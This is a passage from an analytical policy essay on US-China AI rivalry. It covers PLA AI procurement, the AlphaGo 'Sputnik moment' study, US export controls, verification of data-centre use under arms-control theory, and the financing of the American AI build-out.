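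There is firmer data on military purchasing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the winners' names, and checked a subset by hand. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked into the ownership and history of the 338 that had won two or more.

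Nearly three-quarters of those 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Private ownership is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese company stays out of military work. Eleven of the PLA's fifteen largest suppliers, however, were still state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

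The sums are small, however. The 2,090 notices that included a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The "AI-related" category is also broad, covering virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as language models. A company selling the PLA a quarter of a million dollars' worth of software is very different from a hyperscaler building data centres on military orders.

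Secret contracts don't appear in the data, so the true total is almost certainly larger. Companies described their own ownership, and McFaul and colleagues expect many to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also leave open whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. A small company has an ordinary commercial reason to bid, because a public contract can lead to more profitable, invitation-only contracts with the PLA.

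The Chinese AI company DeepSeek illustrates the difference between a state using a company's work and a state directing the company. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a privately owned firm from Shanxi that is eligible for classified projects and builds mainly on Huawei's chips.

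Cheung and Lau describe DeepSeek as moving closer to the party-state, and they think that military-civil fusion made its military use inevitable. But anyone can download and adapt DeepSeek's models, so the PLA could have built these tools without the company's help or consent. The contracts therefore show that China's military benefits from DeepSeek, but not who controls the company. The benefit may be modest for now, since Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese defence researchers found one DeepSeek model too large for small drones and another prone to assigning targets too aggressively.

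Sometimes the evidence for state control is even weaker. A Jamestown Foundation article cited as one concern that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, are in a heavily state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. If being in a subsidised area made a company an instrument of the state, American data centres with local tax concessions would be instruments of the state too.

Americans might also be wrong to measure China's strength mainly by its companies. In *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese patents in technologies the Pentagon considers critical. They found that universities had played a much greater part than state-owned enterprises or government facilities, and that patents were not concentrated in giants such as Huawei. A tally of the largest companies' spending would miss much of that work.

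### Did AlphaGo change Chinese military research?

Published opinions don't show whether anyone acts on them. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Wenquan Xiao tried to measure how the PLA reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The dissertation uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to test whether AlphaGo led the PLA to publish more about AI.

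Answering the question requires an estimate of how much the PLA would have written about AI without AlphaGo. Comparing article counts from before and after 2016 would not provide one. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had made a breakthrough in 2012, and the PLA would probably have written more about AI every year anyway.

Wenquan Xiao used the *synthetic control method*, which makes that estimate from things that the event did not affect. As *A General Synthetic Control Framework of Estimation and Inference* explains, the researcher combines unaffected units so that the blend resembles the affected one before the event, then uses the blend to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In a study like this one, the units might be research topics:

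1. Count the military articles on AI in each year, and do the same for topics that AlphaGo should not have touched, such as radar or ship design.
2. Give each comparison topic a weight, so that the weighted average follows the AI count as closely as possible before 2016.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the years after 2016.
4. Subtract that average from the actual number of AI articles. The difference is the estimated effect.

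Suppose, with invented numbers, that before AlphaGo, AI articles and the blend of comparison topics both stood at 40 a year. If AI articles then rise to 80 and the blend rises to 50, the estimated effect is 30 articles a year, while a simple before-and-after comparison would give 40. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for each comparison topic, as if AlphaGo had concerned that topic instead. If ship design shows a jump of the same size, the jump in AI articles is only weak evidence that AlphaGo had an effect.

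In a dissertation, Wenquan Xiao found a "significant increase" in the PLA's publications on military AI and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The abstract gives no figure for the increase. If "significant" has its statistical meaning, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance but could still be small.

The method also has limits that more data would not remove. Abadie (2021), one of its inventors, warns against using it mechanically without regard to context. Its main problem here is that it attributes to AlphaGo the effects of anything else that affected only AI at about the same time. In October 2016, the year of the match against Lee, the Obama administration published two plans for AI, including a national research strategy. China published its national AI plan in July 2017. A PLA researcher who wrote about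 AI in 2018 could have been responding to AlphaGo, to the American plans or to Beijing's priorities.

American military policy is another possible cause. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitisation"), an article on China's plans for AI in warfare, traces the PLA's early thinking partly to its close study of American defence programmes such as the Third Offset. That was a Pentagon strategy from around 2014 to offset Russian and Chinese military gains with better technology. It began before AlphaGo, so the blend of comparison topics should account for some of its influence, but not for influence that grew over time. If AlphaGo drew researchers away from radar, one of those topics, the blend would fall and make the effect look too large.

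Dates would help to separate these explanations. An increase that began before October 2016 would favour AlphaGo over the American plans. But articles can take months to appear, so the two might be hard to tell apart. The articles' contents also help. Wenquan Xiao's reading of the evidence supports the idea that the PLA took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. A Lawfare account of the PLA's response to AlphaGo describes Chinese military thinkers who expected machines to fight too fast for humans to follow.

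The Sputnik story still warrants a little caution. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, examined Chinese policy documents and news reports and found that the language of the state and of international capital had converged. The label may have become popular partly because a dramatic turning point was useful both to officials who wanted money for AI and to investors who wanted officials' support.

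AlphaGo probably made the PLA pay more attention to AI, though how much more is uncertain. This is useful evidence for the claim about capability, because AlphaGo was a company's product with no military purpose. DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, is based in London, and the PLA presumably thought of the company as American because Google owns it. People in Beijing could find AlphaGo alarming without believing that the US government had ordered it.

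The result applies less directly to data centres. AlphaGo publicly demonstrated what a company could already do, whereas a new data centre shows only that a company has spent money. A PLA researcher might reasonably wait to see what it produces. Publishing is also an easy way to react, and an increase in articles doesn't show that the PLA bought or built anything.

### How Washington stopped trusting civilian buyers

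American officials responded to Chinese companies with export controls, which cost both countries far more than journal articles do. Kot traces how these officials came to doubt that the United States could sell to civilians in China without also supplying the PLA.

In the 1980s, American officials had no need to distinguish between civilian and military buyers in China. The United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar as well as dual-use goods. After the Chinese army's crackdown on protesters in June 1989, the United States banned military sales, but American companies still wanted Chinese customers. The government compromised by letting them sell freely to civilians while restricting sales to the military. Under rules from 1996, for example, civilian buyers could import computers without a licence that were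 more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could.

That arrangement depended on believing that the two kinds of buyer were separate. Chinese reforms made this plausible in the 1990s, as private business grew and state enterprises became corporations with more independent managers. Kot thinks Americans were also overconfident, because many assumed trade would keep making China more liberal. The arrangement was still in place in 2020, when about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technologies subject to controls, and 97.9 percent of them were shipped without a licence.

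The main tool for excluding particular buyers was the Entity List, a Commerce Department register, begun in 1997, of organisations to which American exporters may not freely send controlled goods. In April 2025 it had 1,065 Chinese entries, almost as many as Russia's 1,083, though Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine. The United Arab Emirates came third with 185. Most of the Chinese growth came after May 2019, when the Trump administration listed Huawei. Kot sorted the Chinese entries by the reason for listing them:

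| Reason | 18 May 2019 | 28 March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 | 91 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 |

Military use accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. American officials cited "military-civil fusion" for 175 Chinese companies and "military modernization" for at least 471 entities, with some overlap. These are counts of accusations, and some companies have disputed such labels. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon removed it. Some analysts suspected that officials did so only to avoid disclosing secret intelligence in court.

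The chip controls of October 2022 applied to all of China. Kot quotes two export-control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who thought the controls reflected a belief that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was a security risk, regardless of who used them. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were on none of the three American restriction lists that Kot compared in 2025, but the chip controls applied to all four.

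The order of events fits Kot's view that doubts about who was really civilian helped to widen the controls. But Kot also raises the strong objection that hostility towards China could have caused both the controls and the doubts about Chinese companies, since people who already fear a country tend to see its companies as weapons. Several motives could explain even the Huawei case alone. Officials mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, but also wanted leverage in trade talks.

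To separate the two causes, one would compare two periods in which Americans were equally hostile to China but could identify its civilian companies more easily in one than in the other. Kot doubts that such periods exist, and thinks the causes may be impossible to separate even in principle, because fear of China shapes how Americans see its companies, and what they see adds to the fear.

In the same dissertation as the AlphaGo study, Wenquan Xiao offers a different explanation, arguing that states often impose sanctions just as their leverage is about to disappear and that Washington restricted chips because China was getting close to making its own. If so, officials could have imposed the 2022 controls even if they knew exactly which Chinese companies were civilian. Both explanations could be true, but they differ on whether a Chinese company would benefit from proving its independence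 from the PLA. Such proof might bring some relief if Kot is right, but would make little difference if Wenquan Xiao is.

Kot studied a single case and only American perceptions, so the thesis cannot show that Chinese officials worry about American companies in the same way. Kot suggests that Chinese officials may never have believed in a clean separation between companies and the state. Marx and Engels described the modern state as a committee for managing the affairs of the whole bourgeoisie, and the China specialist Elsa Kania has found that Chinese planners based military-civil fusion partly on a close study of the American defence industry. Chinese scholars' articles about Stargate are consistent with Kot's suggestion, but they are only indirect evidence of what the leadership thinks.

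### From capability to a plan

The reactions researchers have measured mostly support the claim about capability. The PLA could study AlphaGo because AlphaGo showed what American companies could do, and Washington could restrict chips because Chinese companies might one day pass their abilities on to the PLA. Neither side had to believe that the other government had ordered its companies to prepare for domination. Li and Yang make that further claim, as does the Strider study, but both rely largely on official language and government support for the industry, which one would also expect from a government that only wanted economic growth.

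Some Chinese scholars who see state strategy in American AI policy also recommend working with Washington. In *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University say national security is at the core of Trump's AI policy, but they still see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, Xiao Qian argued in a Tsinghua essay collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation.

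This shows that a scholar can regard Stargate as an instrument of American power without concluding that China must answer it with a crash programme of its own. It doesn't prove that these scholars think American intentions are harmless, since the United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while deeply distrusting it.

The distinction also affects what reassurance could achieve. If Washington somehow proved that Meta and Microsoft were building only for paying customers, Li and Yang would have to withdraw much of their argument. But a PLA officer who had watched AlphaGo win would have less reason to change course, because DeepMind's work drew the PLA's attention without needing a military purpose.

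## The view that motive matters little

A Chinese planner could accept that Microsoft builds data centres only for paying customers and still prepare for the Pentagon to want them later. People who think motive matters little believe a prudent government should do this, because commercial compute is easy to convert to state use and intentions change.

### From commercial to state use

Switching a data centre from commercial to military work takes much less effort than switching a shipyard from freighters to warships. The shipyard needs guns, armour and different engines, and the work takes long enough for foreigners to notice. The data centre's operator ends or shrinks some customers' jobs, loads the model and data that the defence ministry wants, and gives the ministry's staff access. The chips, cooling and power line stay as they are. Secret work needs vetted staff and isolated networks,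 which may take a while to set up, but it doesn't need a new building.

The ministry may not have to displace anyone, since it can buy what it needs like any other customer. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

Patell and Guest also give two reasons why a rival might not rely on a government's present intentions, even if it knew them. The first, which they call the *type shift* problem, is Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors or their later selves. A state's type is how restrained or aggressive it is. The second, the *power shift* problem, is that a government behaves as it does today partly because other countries can hurt it. If powerful AI removed that constraint, the government's past restraint would be a poor guide to its future behaviour.

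An inspector could not determine what a government intends, either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) excludes agreements that are only about intentions, because states can verify only claims with observable consequences.

Taken strictly, though, the argument applies to almost any industry. Truck factories can build army trucks, yet governments don't treat every foreign truck factory as a threat. Whether data centres are different depends on how hard it is to tell their civilian and military uses apart, what checking would require, and how much damage a rival could do with them.

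### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Almost every technology has civilian and military uses, so being dual-use cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (International Organization, 2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two features of a technology, its distinguishability and its integration.

Distinguishability depends on four things:

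- physical properties, such as a warship's heavy guns
- the development pathway, meaning whether makers use the same equipment and methods for both versions
- deployment, meaning where and how the owners operate the technology
- how quickly the owners could convert the civilian version to military use

Integration is the range of uses a technology has in the armed forces and in the civilian economy. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap to produce and useful for many tasks. Aircraft are highly integrated in both. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but only a few uses, usually at isolated sites.

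If the civilian and military versions of a technology look alike, a state that uses satellites and spies to check on a rival may find a facility without learning what it is for, so the state has to ask for closer and more frequent access.

High integration makes that access dangerous to grant. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones would also learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war, which buildings an enemy should bomb, and how the company designs its power systems. The more uses a technology has, the more an inspector learns that is unrelated to the agreement. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it had no violation to hide, so a refusal is only weak evidence of bad intentions.

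Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some of them changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement: 2 cases, including long-range rockets from 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: 16 cases, including warships |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them: 6 cases, including nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail: 5 cases, including space technology from 1970 |

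Rockets and satellites are especially useful cases because they moved in opposite directions. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space missions used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both military and civilian facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites surrounded by equipment. American officials could now tell the two apart from a distance. They stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

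Early satellites did only a few distinct jobs, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification. In the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Between 1978 and 1989, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about American activities in space.

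Nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. Inspections became part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship by its guns and armour.

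Changing relations between the superpowers over these years might also explain some of the results. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June of that year. That is a good answer for the 1970s. But the dead zone has only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though one with serious verification problems.

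### Where AI compute fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. But they tested their theory on cases that exclude components such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity that only make weapons work better. Applying the theory to data centres therefore goes beyond their evidence.

It still seems to fit AI fairly well. Data centres look alike from outside whatever they run, and an operator can quickly switch one to a different use. Offices and armed forces also both use AI for many tasks, so an inspector could learn a lot by accident. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, puts large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is a big fixed installation that outsiders can find. But what it runs is hard to guess, just as it is hard to guess whether a fermenter holds beer, vaccine or a biological weapon.

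Motor vehicles are also in the dead zone, yet nobody fears a rival's decisive lead in trucks. Low distinguishability and high integration make a fear hard to dispel, but the fear arises only if a rival believes the technology could do it serious harm.

### A data centre with two kinds of customer

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 chips, which together with their cooling draw 150 megawatts. It rents 95,000 chips to banks, shops and software firms and 5,000 to its country's defence ministry. (All the figures are invented.) A foreign analyst could learn some things about it without the company's help:

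| Feature | Visible from outside? | What it would tell the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Yes, from satellite images and planning records | Roughly how many chips the site can run |
| Cooling | Yes, from the equipment on the roof or beside the halls | Whether the power estimate is plausible |
| Chip deliveries | Partly, from suppliers' sales and trade records | How much work the site could do |
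| User | No | Whether a bank or the ministry is renting the chips |
| Task | No | Whether the chips are checking invoices or picking targets |
| Model | No | What the user's software is capable of |

In a crisis, the ministry raises its share to 60,000 chips. The site draws about as much power as before, because the ministry's jobs have replaced other customers' jobs. No trucks or builders arrive, so the satellite photographs look the same. But the other customers now have 40,000 chips instead of 95,000, and some of them will complain. A foreign government might learn more from a sudden shortage of computing time than from its satellites, unless the company blames the shortage on a technical fault.

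Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that outward signs alone will show whether compute is being used for civilian or military purposes. Even the location of the chips can mislead, because a data centre in one country may belong to an operator from another.

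### What motive still changes

A rival who cares only about capability still needs to predict how much capability there will be, and knowing the motive helps. A company builds as long as it expects customers to cover the cost, so it should slow down if demand falls short or lenders stop lending. A government that wanted to lead whatever the cost might keep building at a loss. A rival who ignored the difference would always have to plan for the worst case, and would probably spend far too much.

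Motive also affects secrecy. A company that rents out computing time has to tell customers what it offers, and usually wants investors to know how fast it is growing. A government preparing a surprise would rather hide the site, or at least its purpose. A huge data centre that nobody advertises is therefore more suspicious than one that openly seeks customers, although companies sometimes keep quiet about a site to avoid helping competitors.

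How quickly a government could convert commercial data centres to state use depends partly on preparation. A government planning to do this would want vetted staff, isolated networks and tested procedures in place beforehand. A company with no military customers has little reason to pay for these. If foreign spies found such preparations at dozens of commercial sites, their government could reasonably worry more than it did about the chips alone.

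Governments can also choose to make military systems easier to recognise. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for military AI, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This might work for systems that a government is willing to label, but it would be less effective with the ministry in the example, which could keep renting ordinary chips from a commercial supplier.

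### How dangerous would a lead be?

Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about what a rival has to fear. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have to get a great many things right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or choose its moves at random. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could find other ways to deliver a bomb.

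If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state such as China could watch the United States build more data centres without fearing invasion, and could wait for better evidence of their purpose. The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces, and that restoring them could lead to an expensive and dangerous arms race.

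Brundage expects much less time to wait, having predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The strategic situation could then change within weeks or months, and a state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not Fearon is right about the engineering.

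Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is uncertainty. Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, murky period before AGI arrives, and that faster progress could be safer if governments could follow it through published test results and the amount of compute in use. But Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness from the start, and much of the argument depends on it. These signs would also show a rival how capable a model was, but not who was using it.

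The case for ignoring motive is therefore strongest if a lead could be decisive and arrive quickly, and weaker if Fearon is right or progress is slower than Brundage expects.

### What a rival could check

Counting chips is among the easiest checks. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and big clusters need a lot of power, so an analyst can estimate a country's total from sales and electricity connections. Harack and colleagues think satellites and other methods that need no cooperation can show the broad shape of a rival's investment in compute and power. These methods reveal only how much a country is investing.

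Published accounts also consist mainly of quantities, but they contain some evidence of purpose. They show what a company spent and borrowed, and whether customers are paying for the result. A breakdown of customers would be better evidence, particularly if it included each customer's share of computing time as well as revenue. But a ministry could buy through a contractor, accounts may leave out secret work, and the mix of customers could change the following year.

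Declared workloads come closer to purpose. An operator reports what its chips ran, and someone else checks the report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four parts:

1. Confirm that the declared work really produced the declared models and outputs.
2. Test whether the models, data and code obey the agreed rules.
3. Account for all the computing time at known data centres.
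4. Look for data centres that nobody declared.

The accounting is possible because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. In the invented data centre, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 3 million chip-days. Suppose the company declares 2.6 million for commercial customers, 150,000 for the ministry and 150,000 of idle time. That leaves 100,000 chip-days unexplained, equivalent to about 3,300 chips running all month. Brundage calls such unexplained capacity *dark compute* and suggests that states could agree to keep it below an acceptable level.

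Baker and colleagues identify six ways to gather the evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, and an engineer who has worked on a military project can say so. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

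Such checks could reveal purpose if it were visible in the model, data or code. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that states might limit specialised military models by restricting the use of weapons data. But their methods cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military tasks. A ministry could also plan its supply routes with an ordinary commercial model. The model and code would look civilian, and only the ministry's questions to the model would show what it was doing.

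On-site inspection has the same difficulty. An inspector could count racks, confirm chip numbers and perhaps notice a guarded room reserved for the ministry, which would be a real clue to the facility's purpose. But nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. To find out, the inspector would need the customers' data, which the company and the ministry both have good reasons to protect. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that a government could at least let inspectors into the building later.

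Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a way to check the work without exposing it:

1. As the chips run, the operator's hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states oversee.
3. The commitment proves that these are the original data and not an innocent substitute.
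4. Software tests the data and releases only the result.

In principle, a state could use this to show that its civilian compute was doing civilian work. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a related method in which organisations inspected each other's code and ran it on data that stayed private. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but might not withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. In the longer 2025 study, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

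If the method worked, it would weaken the link that Vaynman and Volpe found between integration and exposure, because a rival would learn only the answer to one question. Both governments would still have to agree on a test, including whether it should count a defence ministry's payroll, or a weather forecast used by both airlines and bomber crews, as military.

Daley doubts that anyone can keep the rest of the information completely hidden. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI will let a rival infer more from reports it has already stored. The inspected state may respond by sharing less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, and both numbers were political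 judgments about how much doubt to accept.

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model for checking that civilian technology stays civilian. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares them with possible tools for AI, one mechanism at a time. Uranium that has gone into a bomb is missing from the store, but a month of computing time leaves no such gap, and the chips are free for other work the next day. The ministry could also wait until the inspectors had gone home and then take its 60,000 chips. A rival would need continuous records from the site to catch that in time. As Daley points out, a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

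## Who pays for and directs the American build-out

American companies publish enough about their spending for a foreign analyst to work out who pays without on-site inspections. The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Their combined capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) was about $410 billion in 2025 and will probably exceed $720 billion in 2026.

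| Company | 2025 | 2026 (forecasts in October) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $131 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | about $91 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gathered the forecasts from what the companies told investors. The forecasts cover each company's whole business, not just AI. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery vans, and in the third quarter of 2026 only about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent went to its cloud division, which itself hosts many ordinary websites and databases. Meta told investors that its 2026 spending would support both its AI laboratory and its core business, which is mostly advertising. The total therefore overstates what these four companies spend on AI, though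 it leaves out Oracle, OpenAI and other builders.

### Profits, debt and leases

For years these companies could pay for data centres out of profits. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined *free cash flow*, the money left after running the business and paying for capital spending, at $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

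The five largest American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, are borrowing to help pay for the build-out. In the first two months of 2026 they sold $45 billion of bonds in the United States, nearly half as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet also sold a 100-year sterling bond.

They have promised to pay far more later. Bloomberg's count for the same four companies and Oracle includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). The count includes some unrelated items, such as Meta's consumer hardware, and omits existing leases and debt. Adding it to the capital spending would be a mistake, because an order for chips becomes capital spending when the chips arrive.

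Shareholders have noticed the risk. Alphabet's shares dipped in July 2026 despite quarterly revenue of $119.8 billion, and *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) attributes the dip to heavy AI spending. In October, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reported a similar reaction to Amazon's results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tried to reassure investors by saying that the cloud division could have a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years.

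Fitzgerald keeps a slightly mocking tally of how often executives mention superintelligence when discussing their companies' results. The count for Amazon and Alphabet was zero. This is only modest evidence of motive, since companies adapt their story to the audience and talk to Washington about China instead. But investors can withhold money if they don't believe the story, so what executives tell them is probably better evidence than what they tell Washington. Invezz describes executives who worry that the spending will hurt profits but believe that anyone who pulls back will lose to competitors, as we would expect from Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of a race between companies.

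### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has no advertising or retail business to pay for its data centres, so its accounts show more directly whether AI can pay for itself. In November 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public, it added its third-quarter results to its securities filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures:

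| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and share-based pay, it made an operating profit. Most of the much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, came from an accounting charge recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value, a sign of investors' enthusiasm more than of failing sales.

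Future commitments are a better measure of the size of the bet. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due, which doesn't include salaries. The whole commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at that pace.

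Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year. But it could not keep much of its capacity idle for a government, or rent it out below the market price, unless it had another way to pay its suppliers. Competition is already pushing prices down, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

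Some of these commitments overlap with the hyperscalers' own. Anthropic promises to rent machines from Amazon, and Amazon orders the chips for them, so adding the two amounts counts part of the same data centre twice. Nvidia complicates the accounts further by investing in AI developers and data-centre builders that buy its chips, as IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals* describes. A rival who added up the announcements would get a national total well above what companies will build.

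### How much does Washington buy?

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million each, or $800 million altogether. The middle of the 2026 spending forecasts for the four big spenders is $730 billion, roughly 900 times as much. If only half of that were for AI, it would still be about 450 times the awards' combined ceiling.

Comparing the contract with capital spending is a little unfair, because a contract pays for a service, while capital spending buys the machines that supply it to many customers for years. Revenue is a fairer comparison. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the maximum value of its Pentagon award was little more than one day's revenue.

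The federal government also buys general cloud computing. A 2022 Pentagon contract lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for up to $9 billion of work over several years. Even if the Pentagon spent all of it in one year, it would equal about 1.2 percent of the four big spenders' capital spending. Any secret contracts would raise the federal share, but they would have to be enormous to make the government the main customer.

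The government probably gives more help through taxes. Since July 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can cut its federal tax bill by $2.1 billion in the first year, compared with $420 million under the ordinary five-year schedule. It gives up later deductions in return, so the benefit is mainly that it pays tax later. The deduction is poor evidence of a plan for AI, because a tractor maker can claim it too.

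### Stargate before and after the White House

Stargate, the project that Chinese scholars most often cite as state strategy, began while Joe Biden was president, before Donald Trump announced it. In March 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer of that name that might cost $100 billion. Construction at Abilene, Texas, which became the flagship site, began in the second quarter of 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres.

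When Trump presented Stargate in January 2025, Oracle's Larry Ellison said his company was already building ten data centres in Texas. In a statement reprinted in AIwire's *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI* (2025), the partners said they planned to spend $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years. They mentioned no federal grant, loan or shareholding. The only state with a stake was the United Arab Emirates, through MGX.

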